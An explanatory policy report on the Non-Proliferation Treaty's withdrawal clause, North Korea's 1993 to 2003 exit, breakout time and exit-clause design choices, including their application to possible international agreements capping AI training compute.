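# North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the design of exit clauses for two-tier agreements, including on AI

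## What the treaty allows and why leaving it matters

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and requires all other members to renounce them. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force on 5 March 1970 and now has 191 states parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside it. North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal. It did so after breaking its obligations and then built nuclear weapons, a path its government calls "irreversible", as SpaceWar reported in May 2026.

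The NPT is a two-tier agreement, a treaty that permits some members a capability it forbids or caps for the rest, called junior members. Many treaties have an exit clause, which sets out when and how a member may withdraw. This clause is especially important in a two-tier agreement because a junior member that leaves regains the legal freedom to acquire what the other tier has, and keeps what it learned and built as a member.

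### The two tiers and the bargain between them

The treaty divides its members into two tiers by date. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and testing a nuclear device later does not change its status.

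The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven articles, a few of which set out the central bargain. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons. In exchange, Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" of all members to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race.

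These duties differ considerably in precision. Article II is a ban that applies from the day a state joins. Article VI requires negotiation but sets no deadline for the five to disarm, and they still have their weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the 2026 review conference that commitments "remain unfulfilled".

The duty to accept inspection is also unequal, since Article III places it only on the non-nuclear-weapon states. Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear-weapon states objected to this during the negotiations in 1967, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The United States later signed an inspection agreement that the NPT did not require. It has been in force since 1980, and the bureau traces it to those negotiations.

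### How safeguards work

Safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Article III leaves the inspection procedures to a separate agreement that each junior member must negotiate with the IAEA. A state that joins late must start talks by the day it joins and have the agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks. North Korea missed that deadline. It became a party on 12 December 1985, but its agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992, more than six years later, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003).

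Under that agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), the state keeps its own accounts of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, divided into zones known as material balance areas. IAEA inspectors check the accounts with independent measurements and observations. Containment and surveillance, in practice seals and cameras, cover the time between visits. For each zone, the agency calculates how much material it cannot account for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. Under Article 28, the aim is to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

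Inspectors can report what they find, but they cannot seize material or close a plant. Under Article 19, if the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, it may take the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board does not have to prove diversion, which helps when a government is obstructing inspectors. But the consequences depend on other governments. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* that the NPT, unlike the treaties that ban chemical weapons and nuclear tests, has no built-in mechanism for dealing with non-compliance.

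### Article X(1), element by element

The exit clause of the NPT is the first paragraph of Article X. It is three sentences long.

Article X of the treaty gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". A state needs no vote or consent from the other members to leave. The five nuclear-weapon states have the same right, but they would gain far less from leaving because the treaty already lets them keep their arsenals.

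A state may withdraw "if it decides" that certain conditions hold. The law professor Daniel Joyner argues in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that because these words precede all the conditions, the withdrawing state judges whether each one is met. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging because no outside body rules on the decision. On Joyner's reading, other governments and the Security Council may criticise a withdrawal but cannot veto or overrule it. He sees only one limit, the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, which here means deciding sincerely and without pretext.

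To withdraw, a state must decide that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have occurred. On a natural reading, the events must concern nuclear weapons or nuclear energy, so a trade dispute or an ordinary change of government would not qualify. But the treaty does not define "extraordinary" or give examples.

Those events must also have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The phrase suggests a high bar, close to a threat to national survival, but the state judges for itself whether it has been met. Clauses with this wording, known as supreme-interests clauses, are common in arms control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found the same wording in the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles and the 1991 treaty on strategic arms, both between the United States and the Soviet Union.

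The second sentence of Article X(1) requires a state to notify all other parties and the Security Council three months before it withdraws. During this notice period the state remains a full member, bound by the ban on weapons and the duty to accept inspectors. The article gives the Council no role beyond receiving the notice.

Under the third sentence, the notice must include a statement of the extraordinary events that the state "regards as" having jeopardized its supreme interests, which again leaves the judgment to the state. Joyner, following the legal scholar Masahiko Asada, treats the notice and the statement as procedural duties. On this view, a state that handles them badly has broken a rule and may owe some kind of reparation, but it has still left. Finke notes, however, that many members do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, the only one so far.

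Article X(1) does not require a state to have complied with the treaty before withdrawing, so a state can give notice while inspectors are investigating it. The article also does not require the state to return equipment or material it obtained as a member, or to accept inspections after it leaves.

### The gap

A junior member may lawfully build most of what a weapons programme needs. Reactors produce plutonium, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to the few per cent that most power reactors use, and the same machines can enrich it further to the much higher share that a bomb requires. Before the NPT existed, the IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already described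 peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the technology for producing weapons material.

At the 2005 review conference, some states and the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the sensitive parts of the fuel cycle a "loophole", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Many other states replied that new limits would amount to rewriting Article IV. Both sides had a point, because the right to the technology is part of what junior members received for agreeing not to build a bomb, and it also brings them closer to being able to build one.

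While a state remains a member, safeguards partly make up for this. But under Article 26 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, the agreement stays in force only while North Korea is a party to the NPT. When a state leaves, its promise not to build weapons and the inspections that check the promise therefore end on the same day. The IAEA's Director General relied on this link in a September 1993 letter, which is summarized in a United Nations document. He argued that North Korea was still a party because it had suspended its first attempt to withdraw, so its safeguards agreement remained fully operative.

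Older safeguards may still apply after a state leaves the treaty, but they can cover very little. In 1977, before it joined the NPT, North Korea accepted safeguards on a research reactor and a small experimental assembly. Article 23 of its later NPT safeguards agreement suspended these earlier safeguards only while that agreement was in force, so on its wording they would resume afterwards. They would not cover anything North Korea had built since.

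A government can therefore join the treaty, acquire the plants and trained staff, give three months' notice, and leave with both. If it has met its obligations until then, none of these steps breaks the treaty.

Withdrawal from the treaty is a current issue. According to the United Nations, the 2026 review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was expected to discuss "measures to address withdrawal from the Treaty". The conference closed without an agreed outcome. In November, Euronews (2026) reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* that Iranian members of parliament were discussing whether to leave. Ten days later one of them, Azizi, announced that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе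 из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*.

### Breakout and breakout time

Breakout is a state's rapid move from permitted activity to the forbidden capability, and breakout time is how long that move takes. For enriched uranium, dividing the remaining enrichment work by the work the state's plants can do each day gives a rough estimate. Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapon grade comes before it reaches the level of reactor fuel, so a state with a lawful stock of fuel has already done much of it.

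Suppose a junior member has a stock of reactor fuel, and turning enough of it into material for one bomb would take 1,200 units of enrichment work (the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy). If its plant performs 20 units a day, its breakout time is 60 days, not counting the time needed to build the bomb itself. Those 60 days are also the other members' response window, the time they have to detect a breakout, decide and act before it succeeds. If the junior member starts in secret while still in the treaty and inspectors notice on day 20, the others have 40 days left to agree on a response and carry it out.

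Now suppose the same state gives notice under Article X(1) instead. For 90 days it obeys every rule while doubling the size of its plant, which Article IV allows. Inspectors record the new machines but can do nothing about them. On day 91 the state is free of the treaty and starts enriching at 40 units a day. It finishes in 30 days, with no inspectors present. The other members have had 120 days since the notice, twice as long as in the secret case. But governments that wait for a violation before acting would have only the last 30, because the state broke no rule during the first 90.

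### The same structure in AI

A two-tier AI agreement would reserve the most advanced AI development for a joint lab run by several states, and cap the compute (computing power) that national developers may use to train a model. Finke considers a global project of this kind with everyone else restricted. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) combines an NPT-style agreement on advanced chips with a joint project led by the United States and its allies. The gap could open here for the same reason as in the nuclear case. A capped developer could lawfully own large data centres, because it needs them to serve customers and to train models below the cap, and it could employ people who know how to train larger models. The chips that serve customers can also train a model above the cap. If outside monitoring of those chips depended on membership, as nuclear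 safeguards do, it would stop when the developer's government left the agreement.

Breakout time might also shrink year by year without anyone breaking the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models this for a simpler arrangement, a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and total computing power doubles every six months. If the country behind secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74, although the gap between the two countries' systems has not changed. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start and too slow a year later. The figures are illustrative, since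 Gan assumed many of the inputs, and they describe two rivals rather than a joint lab with capped members. The same mechanism applies under any rule that limits what developers do with their chips but lets them buy more, such as a cap on training runs.

No two-tier AI agreement exists as of early December 2026. In July Finke described efforts towards any international agreement to limit AI as "still in very early stages". In September world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, that the calls were welcome but that the situation required practical solutions. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that leading AI companies agree on shared limits for superintelligence (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), but the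 proposal bound no government.

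## How North Korea left, 1993 to 2003

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under Article X(1) in March 1993, suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day. Other governments have never agreed on whether this ended its membership.

### Joining late, 1985 to 1992

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 in the hope of getting reactors. According to the government's account, published by its state news agency, KCNA (2003), North Korea had tried to buy light-water reactors, the usual type for power stations, from Canada, Sweden and France, but Western export controls had blocked the sales. The Soviet Union was willing to help if North Korea joined the treaty and accepted safeguards. The two governments agreed on three reactors, but the project never got beyond a survey of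 the land.

The safeguards agreement came into force nearly five years after the treaty's deadline. Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997) describes how other members increasingly criticized North Korea, notably at the 1990 review conference, while it set political conditions for signing. North Korea wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and to stop Team Spirit, a joint exercise with South Korean forces that North Korea called a rehearsal for nuclear war.

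North Korea got much of this. President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, and in January 1992 the United States and South Korea halted Team Spirit. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement on 30 January. Its parliament approved the agreement on the stated premise that no NPT member would station nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula or threaten the country with them. Eleven months after the agreement entered into force, the government cited that premise as a reason to leave the NPT.

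### The undeclared plutonium

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and plants. Until then the agency had officially known of only the two small research facilities under safeguards since 1977. The list added a working 5-megawatt reactor, a fuel plant, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was in fact a reprocessing plant. Fischer estimates that one of the reactors under construction, a 50-megawatt unit due for completion in 1995, could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year.

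North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from reprocessing. If the declaration was true, the samples should have matched each other and the recorded history of the fuel. They did not, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992. The analysis pointed to several reprocessing operations, and therefore to more plutonium than North Korea had declared, but it could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

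Nuclear waste could settle the question, and American satellite images showed two camouflaged structures that looked like waste stores. IAEA officials briefly visited one site in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had an underground level. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and that the agency was using a third party's intelligence. The IAEA replied that military control could not exempt a site if the agency had reason to think it relevant.

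On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked North Korea for access under Article 73 of its safeguards agreement. That article provides for special inspections, which can go beyond the routine locations when the state's own information is inadequate. The agency had never tried to use this power at an undeclared site. On 25 February its Board of Governors called access "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month.

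*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a 2026 paper, counts the North Korean case as a partial success because inspections exposed the violation and gave other governments grounds to act. Inspections began in May 1992 and found the first discrepancies within about two months, which supports that view. But exposing the violation also began the process that led to North Korea's withdrawal.

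### The first notice, March to June 1993

North Korea declared its withdrawal on 12 March 1993, fifteen days after the Board's resolution. (The first notice sometimes appears with the date 1994, as in one passage of du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, but the IAEA reprinted the dated statement in April 1993.)

North Korea gave two main reasons for withdrawing. The United States and South Korea had resumed their Team Spirit military exercises, and the IAEA's Board had demanded an inspection of military sites that North Korea said had nothing to do with nuclear work. It argued that opening the sites would legitimise spying by a country with which it was still formally in conflict, and would lead to further demands. It also accused the IAEA of a double standard for ignoring American nuclear bases in South Korea. It said its position would not change "until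 the United States stops its nuclear threats" and the IAEA became impartial again. By naming these conditions, North Korea showed that it was open to an offer, and events over the next three months confirmed this.

The notice met most of the formal requirements of Article X(1). It invoked supreme interests and gave reasons, and the foreign minister wrote to the president of the Security Council the same day. The notice period would end on 12 June. Blix replied at once that the treaty and the safeguards agreement remained in force until then, and asked again to send inspectors. On 16 March North Korea refused to receive them. According to a Blix report quoted by KCNA, North Korea let inspectors in during May to change tapes and batteries in monitoring equipment. Inspectors never got into the two disputed sites.

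Other governments used the time mostly to record their objections. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, the treaty's depositaries (the keepers of its official texts), questioned North Korea's stated reasons in a statement that the United Nations (1993) circulated. On 8 April the Security Council's members encouraged the IAEA to keep consulting North Korea (UN Security Council, 1993). On 11 May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to honour its safeguards agreement. The resolution carried no penalty. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the treaty, write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that China would not agree to compel North Korea to stay.

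A bilateral deal stopped the withdrawal. On 11 June, after several rounds of talks, the United States and North Korea issued a joint statement. The United States promised not to use or threaten force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

### The Agreed Framework

Nobody had settled which obligations still applied to a member that had suspended its notice of withdrawal. North Korea claimed a "unique status". In a 1994 statement that the IAEA reproduced, it described its safeguards agreement as "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, the day its withdrawal would have taken effect. According to a United Nations document, its atomic energy minister had told Blix in September 1993 that letting inspectors maintain their equipment was "more than enough". That December, Blix reported that such limited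 access could no longer give any meaningful assurance that the declared plants were peaceful.

The claim to a unique status is unsound because suspending the withdrawal left the safeguards agreement in force, as Blix had argued in September 1993. North Korea used the suspension to remain a member while refusing the inspections that membership required.

The dispute became a crisis in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor. Blix had proposed a method that would let inspectors reconstruct the reactor's history and estimate how much plutonium was missing, but North Korea removed the fuel so quickly and haphazardly that such a reconstruction became virtually impossible. In June the IAEA's Board cut off most technical aid to North Korea, which then quit the agency, although this ended neither its NPT membership nor its safeguards agreement. The United States proposed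 sanctions, which North Korea warned would mean war. The American government seriously considered military action, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. Former President Jimmy Carter then met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang, and negotiations resumed.

They produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea undertook to:

- freeze the 5-megawatt reactor, the two unfinished reactors, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, with IAEA inspectors checking the freeze, and eventually dismantle them;
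- store the spent fuel and not reprocess it in North Korea;
- remain a party to the NPT;
- comply fully with its safeguards agreement once a significant part of the promised new reactors was complete, but before delivery of their key nuclear components.

The United States undertook to:

- organise a consortium to finance and supply two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, at an estimated cost of $4 billion and with a target date of 2003;
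- arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, 500,000 tonnes a year, until the first reactor was ready;
- give formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons.

Both sides also promised to ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations.

The terms postponed the inspection that had caused the crisis. Fischer reports that observers expected the IAEA to wait at least five to seven years for access to the waste sites. He writes that the United States in effect accepted uncertainty about plutonium already separated in exchange for an end to further separation. American critics objected that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping what it should never have started, and that other states would follow its example. In Fischer's judgment, no one offered a credible alternative. The International Peace Institute credits the freeze with halting plutonium production,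 under IAEA verification, until 2002. But the plants and the spent fuel remained in place, so North Korea could restart production.

### The collapse in 2002

By 2002 both sides had complaints. North Korea complained through KCNA that the consortium had signed the reactor contract almost eight months late, that construction had barely begun by the year the first reactor was due, that the oil came irregularly, and that the United States had kept most economic sanctions until September 1999. The IAEA confirmed that the reactor project had run late, though it had been on schedule since February 2000. The builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and expected to deliver key nuclear components in mid-2005.

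The IAEA had held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea without progress on the main issues. In September 2000 it estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea would not discuss a programme for that work. It said it owed full inspections only after large parts of the new reactors had arrived, while the United States wanted them to begin.

In early October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly visited Pyongyang. On 16 October the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged to him a programme to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) records that North Korea at first neither confirmed nor denied this. It later denied having made the admission, and KCNA, the state news agency, dismissed the charge as baseless. By 2010, according to the International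 Peace Institute, North Korea was saying that it was developing an enrichment programme, though that does not establish what it had in 2002.

The reactor consortium stopped the oil shipments from December. The IAEA asked for an explanation and received none. On 29 November its Board demanded one and deplored North Korea's repeated public statements that it was entitled to nuclear weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. The IAEA records that North Korea announced on 12 December that it was lifting the freeze, began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors to leave on 27 December. Its withdrawal notice was still suspended, so it remained a party to the treaty and owed the inspections it was shutting down.

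On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board called for North Korea's urgent cooperation. Four days later North Korea announced that its withdrawal would come into force "automatically and immediately" on 11 January. In a letter to the Security Council and the treaty's members, the government objected to President George W. Bush calling the country part of an "axis of evil", and to what it saw as American plans for a pre-emptive strike. KCNA added that American media had reported in March 2002 that North Korea was one of seven countries on a list of nuclear targets. By North Korea's account, the United States had broken its promise not to threaten a nuclear attack and had then stopped supplying oil, the last commitment it was still keeping. The government also denied that it intended to make nuclear weapons. It said its nuclear work would serve electricity production "at the present stage", and offered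 to prove this through separate checks with the United States if the Americans ended their hostile policy.

### Was one day of notice enough?

North Korea argued that it could leave the treaty overnight in 2003 because it had served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. It gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal on 11 June. On its reading, the suspension paused the notice period without resetting it, so only one day remained when North Korea ended the suspension on 10 January 2003.

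Article X(1) does not mention suspension, which gives North Korea some room to argue that its notice period was only paused. The United States had accepted the word "suspend" in the joint statement of June 1993, and KCNA quotes an American official, Thomas Hubbard, as expressing understanding for North Korea's "unique status" that December. These statements show that the United States accepted a pause, but not that it agreed the notice already served would still count a decade later.

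The purpose of the notice period weighs against the argument. Bunn and Timerbaev cite the Soviet delegate's explanation in the 1968 negotiations that a notice with reasons would help the Security Council do its work. They conclude that the three months were meant to give the Council time to consult, gather information and negotiate a response. Bunn and Rhinelander point out in *NPT Withdrawal* that the 2003 announcement left the Council only one day. If time served before a suspension still counted, any member could give notice, suspend it on the last day and permanently keep the option of leaving at a day's notice.

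Bunn and Timerbaev also identify a problem with North Korea's reasons. In 2003, North Korea counted the notice period from 1993 but justified its withdrawal with later events, the "axis of evil" speech and the reported target list. If the 2003 announcement completed the 1993 notice, it had to rest on the reasons given in 1993, namely a military exercise and the conduct of inspectors. If the government wanted to rely on the newer events, it had to give a new notice and wait another three months.

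North Korea's conduct in the intervening years does not settle its status under the treaty either. In the Agreed Framework it had promised to remain a party, which is hard to reconcile with a withdrawal notice one day from taking effect. Yet KCNA wrote in 2003 that if the reactors had arrived on time "we would have returned to the treaty", as though North Korea had already left.

The one-day argument is weak, but that does not mean the withdrawal failed. In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the law professor Kirgis (2003) agrees that North Korea did not give the required notice but, like Joyner, treats this as a broken promise and not as a bar to leaving. He thought it uncertain whether the exit took effect at once or after the three months had run. *International Law and North Korean Nuclear Testing*, a later note from the American Society of International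 Law, also holds that the claim of immediate effect did not void the whole withdrawal. A clause stating that "withdrawal takes effect three months after notice" would settle the timing, which "shall give notice three months in advance" leaves open. The rules for restarting a notice are best set when its length is chosen.

### The stated reasons and the earlier violation

Bunn and Timerbaev judge North Korea's reasons inadequate in both 1993 and 2003. Military exercises took place in South Korea many times before and after 1993, so that year's exercise was not extraordinary. In their view, it did not concern the treaty's subject matter either, because it involved no nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own from South Korea in 1991. They also see no link between the inspectors' alleged bias and the spread of nuclear weapons.

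North Korea had accepted special inspections in its own safeguards agreement. If a demand for one counts as an extraordinary event, a member can turn any attempt to enforce the treaty into a reason for leaving it. But a non-nuclear state that believes a nuclear power has put it on a target list does have a complaint related to the treaty's subject, nuclear weapons. In this respect, North Korea's 2003 reasons were stronger than its 1993 reasons, but its argument that only one day remained on its 1993 notice excluded them.

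Kirgis reads the clause as letting the withdrawing state judge its own reasons, so in his view the exit does not depend on whether its allegations are true. Even if the state has a duty of good faith, he notes, the treaty gives nobody the task of deciding whether it has met that duty. Other members can reject the reasons, as the depositaries did in 1993, but on this view their rejection does not stop the exit. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that the clause requires a statement of reasons so that others can judge them. They argue that the Security Council could delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatened the peace. That power comes from the UN Charter, however, and depends on the votes of the permanent members. The disagreement therefore matters less in practice, since both accounts leave the state free to withdraw unless the Council acts.

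The treaty's text did not bar North Korea from leaving after an earlier violation, either. Ford stresses in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea announced its withdrawal after being caught in undeclared plutonium work, and completed it after American officials had confronted it over enrichment. A rule requiring compliance before exit would still have faced a timing problem, because when North Korea gave its first notice, the IAEA's Board had demanded an inspection but did not formally find a breach until 20 days later. By January 2003, that finding was almost ten years old, and IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei could speak of "chronic non-compliance" since 1993. From 2005, several governments made proposals on the separate question of whether a state remains responsible for such breaches after it leaves.

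### The Security Council, January to April 2003

If the announcement of 10 January counts as a new notice, the other members had until 10 April to respond. About a month of that had passed when the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. Russia called the referral premature. American officials reassured doubtful governments that they were not yet seeking sanctions.

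The Council discussed the referral in a closed meeting on 19 February and passed it to experts. It next discussed the issue on 9 April, the day before the three months ended. The United States had led a push for a public statement criticising North Korea, but China, with strong Russian support, blocked the statement at a meeting of the five permanent members on 8 April. A Chinese spokesman said Council intervention could not help resolve the issue. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, called condemnation "a bad idea" and wanted direct talks between the United States and North Korea. After the 9 April meeting, the Council's president, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser of Mexico, told reporters only that members had expressed concern and would follow developments.

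Several things made a stronger response less likely. The invasion of Iraq in March had divided the Council, and North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Du Preez and Potter add that the United States had helped put the matter on the agenda but did not press for action, and the American ambassador called the result "an acceptable outcome". More notice would have given the Council more time after the Iraq crisis, but the permanent members disagreed about whether the Council should be involved at all.

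On 6 April North Korea's foreign ministry stated that the withdrawal had already taken effect and that talk of a 10 April date was "meaningless". It argued that Iraq had accepted disarmament inspections and been invaded anyway. Three months earlier North Korea had still been asking for a non-aggression treaty with the United States. The ministry now doubted that even such a treaty would protect the country, and concluded that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could.

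### From the spent fuel to the 2006 test

When the inspectors left, about 8,000 spent fuel rods were in storage at Yongbyon, the site of the reactor and the reprocessing plant. In March 2003, a group of former American officials, including former Defense Secretary William Perry, estimated that the rods held enough plutonium for five or six weapons. They warned that North Korea was apparently already moving the rods beyond the reach of inspectors and air strikes. American officials said the reactor had restarted in late February. The IAEA saw signs of activity in satellite images but could not confirm the restart without inspectors on site.

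Within a few months of the withdrawal announcement, the United States reported evidence of activity at the reprocessing plant and suspected that North Korea was separating plutonium from the stored rods. In February 2005 North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons. It unloaded more fuel from the reactor that year, and analysts estimated that this fuel was enough for another one to three devices.

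Meanwhile, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States had been meeting North Korea in the Six-Party Talks since August 2003. In September 2005 North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT. The agreement broke down almost immediately in disputes over when North Korea would get a light-water reactor and over American action against a Macao bank that held North Korean money. In October 2006 North Korea carried out its first nuclear test, with an estimated yield of less than one kiloton, and the Security Council responded with sanctions.

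The test came three years and nine months after the withdrawal announcement, but North Korea's breakout time was probably much shorter. It already had spent fuel and a reprocessing plant beside it, so observers in early 2003 expected it to have enough plutonium for weapons within months. The work had also begun before the withdrawal, since North Korea removed the fuel rods from the reactor in 1994, while it was still a member of the treaty. Other governments had time to act before the test, but they no longer had inspectors who could tell them how much time was left.

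### In or out

There are still three views on whether and when North Korea left the treaty. North Korea says it left on 11 January 2003, and Ford also treats the exit as complete that month. Du Preez and Potter, writing just before 10 April, reported the general view that withdrawal would take effect on that date, because the January announcement had started a new three-month period. Others hold that North Korea never validly left. On 10 April Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yasuo Fukuda, said that there was no international consensus that it had withdrawn and that Japan would keep asking it to observe the treaty. In 2005 the G8 group of large economies called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which Bunn and Timerbaev read as implying that it was still a member.

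Some of North Korea's conduct was lawful only if it left the treaty on 11 January rather than 10 April. When it restarted the reactor without inspectors in February, it broke no treaty duty if it had already left, but committed another violation if it was still a member. ElBaradei took the second position in March, when he described the operation of the reactor as a breach of the safeguards agreement. He made his statements before 10 April, so they do not settle whether North Korea left on that date.

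Of the three, 10 April fits the text best. It gives the other members the three months' notice they were promised and leaves the judgment of supreme interests to the withdrawing state. The January date depends on a right to carry over earlier notice, which Article X(1) does not contain. The view that North Korea never left depends on someone other than North Korea having authority to reject its reasons, and the article gives no one that authority. Joyner likewise places North Korea outside the treaty, on the same legal footing as India, Israel and Pakistan.

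The NPT's members have avoided saying whether North Korea has left the treaty. An IAEA official told Reuters in April 2003 that only the members could decide, and that they met only once every five years. In February, about 115 governments of the Non-Aligned Movement had come close to calling on North Korea to reverse its withdrawal.

North Korea's delegation reportedly persuaded the summit to drop the passage, and the final declaration only "noted the withdrawal". North Korea did not attend the 2005 review conference, where the chair dealt with the question of its status by keeping the country's nameplate to one side. United Nations documents continued to list North Korea as a party but described its status as "uncertain".

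The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for this reluctance. If North Korea came back, it would be convenient never to have recorded an official withdrawal. Recognising the exit would also have forced members either to punish the use of a right that Article X affirms or to do nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. And it would have created a new category, the former non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons. But leaving the question open also gave North Korea something to offer in negotiations, a "return to the NPT".

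North Korea treats the matter as closed. In a statement dated 6 May 2026, during the latest review conference, its UN ambassador, Kim Song, said the country "will not be bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty under any circumstances whatsoever" (Euronews, 2026). He called any attempt to hold it to the treaty's obligations a "wanton violation" of international law (Bernama, *N. Korea Not Bound by NPT Under Any Circumstances*, 2026). In September, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son-gyong told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally" (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026).

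## Choosing the grounds for leaving and who judges them

Under Article X(1), North Korea was the judge of its own reasons for leaving the NPT. Someone drafting a new two-tier agreement has four main options:

- no exit clause, so that the general law of treaties decides whether a member may leave;
- a self-judging supreme-interests clause like the NPT's;
- a list of events that justify leaving;
- exit only with the approval of a council or of the other members.

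Negotiators in the 1960s discussed something close to each of these before they settled on the self-judging clause.

### How Article X got its wording

The clause comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first American and British draft, from August 1962, which Bunn and Timerbaev quote, instead let a state withdraw if another party had broken the treaty, or if a nuclear explosion by an outsider might jeopardise its security. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, mention another ground under discussion, an explosion that nobody could trace to a particular state. The draft also let a state that wanted to leave request a conference of all the parties to "assess the significance of the situation".

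The list met an American need, because some senators might have insisted on a right to resume American tests if China tested in the atmosphere. China was not expected to join the treaty and might soon test, as it did in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any state could drop obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China. The negotiators dropped the conference and settled on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which they kept vague to cover a Chinese test without offending China by mentioning one.

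When the United States and the Soviet Union reused the clause for the NPT, they added requirements that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and state the events behind its decision. The Soviet Union had seen no need for a clause, since it believed a sovereign state could always leave, and it feared that a clause might seem to deny that right. The United States insisted on one, again citing the Senate. Romania tried to delete the statement of reasons, arguing that what the notice said was the withdrawing government's own business. Brazil objected to notifying the Council because some of its members might not belong to the treaty. Mohamed Shaker, whose history of the negotiations Nielsen and Simpson draw on, called the added requirements "an additional brake on hasty withdrawal action".

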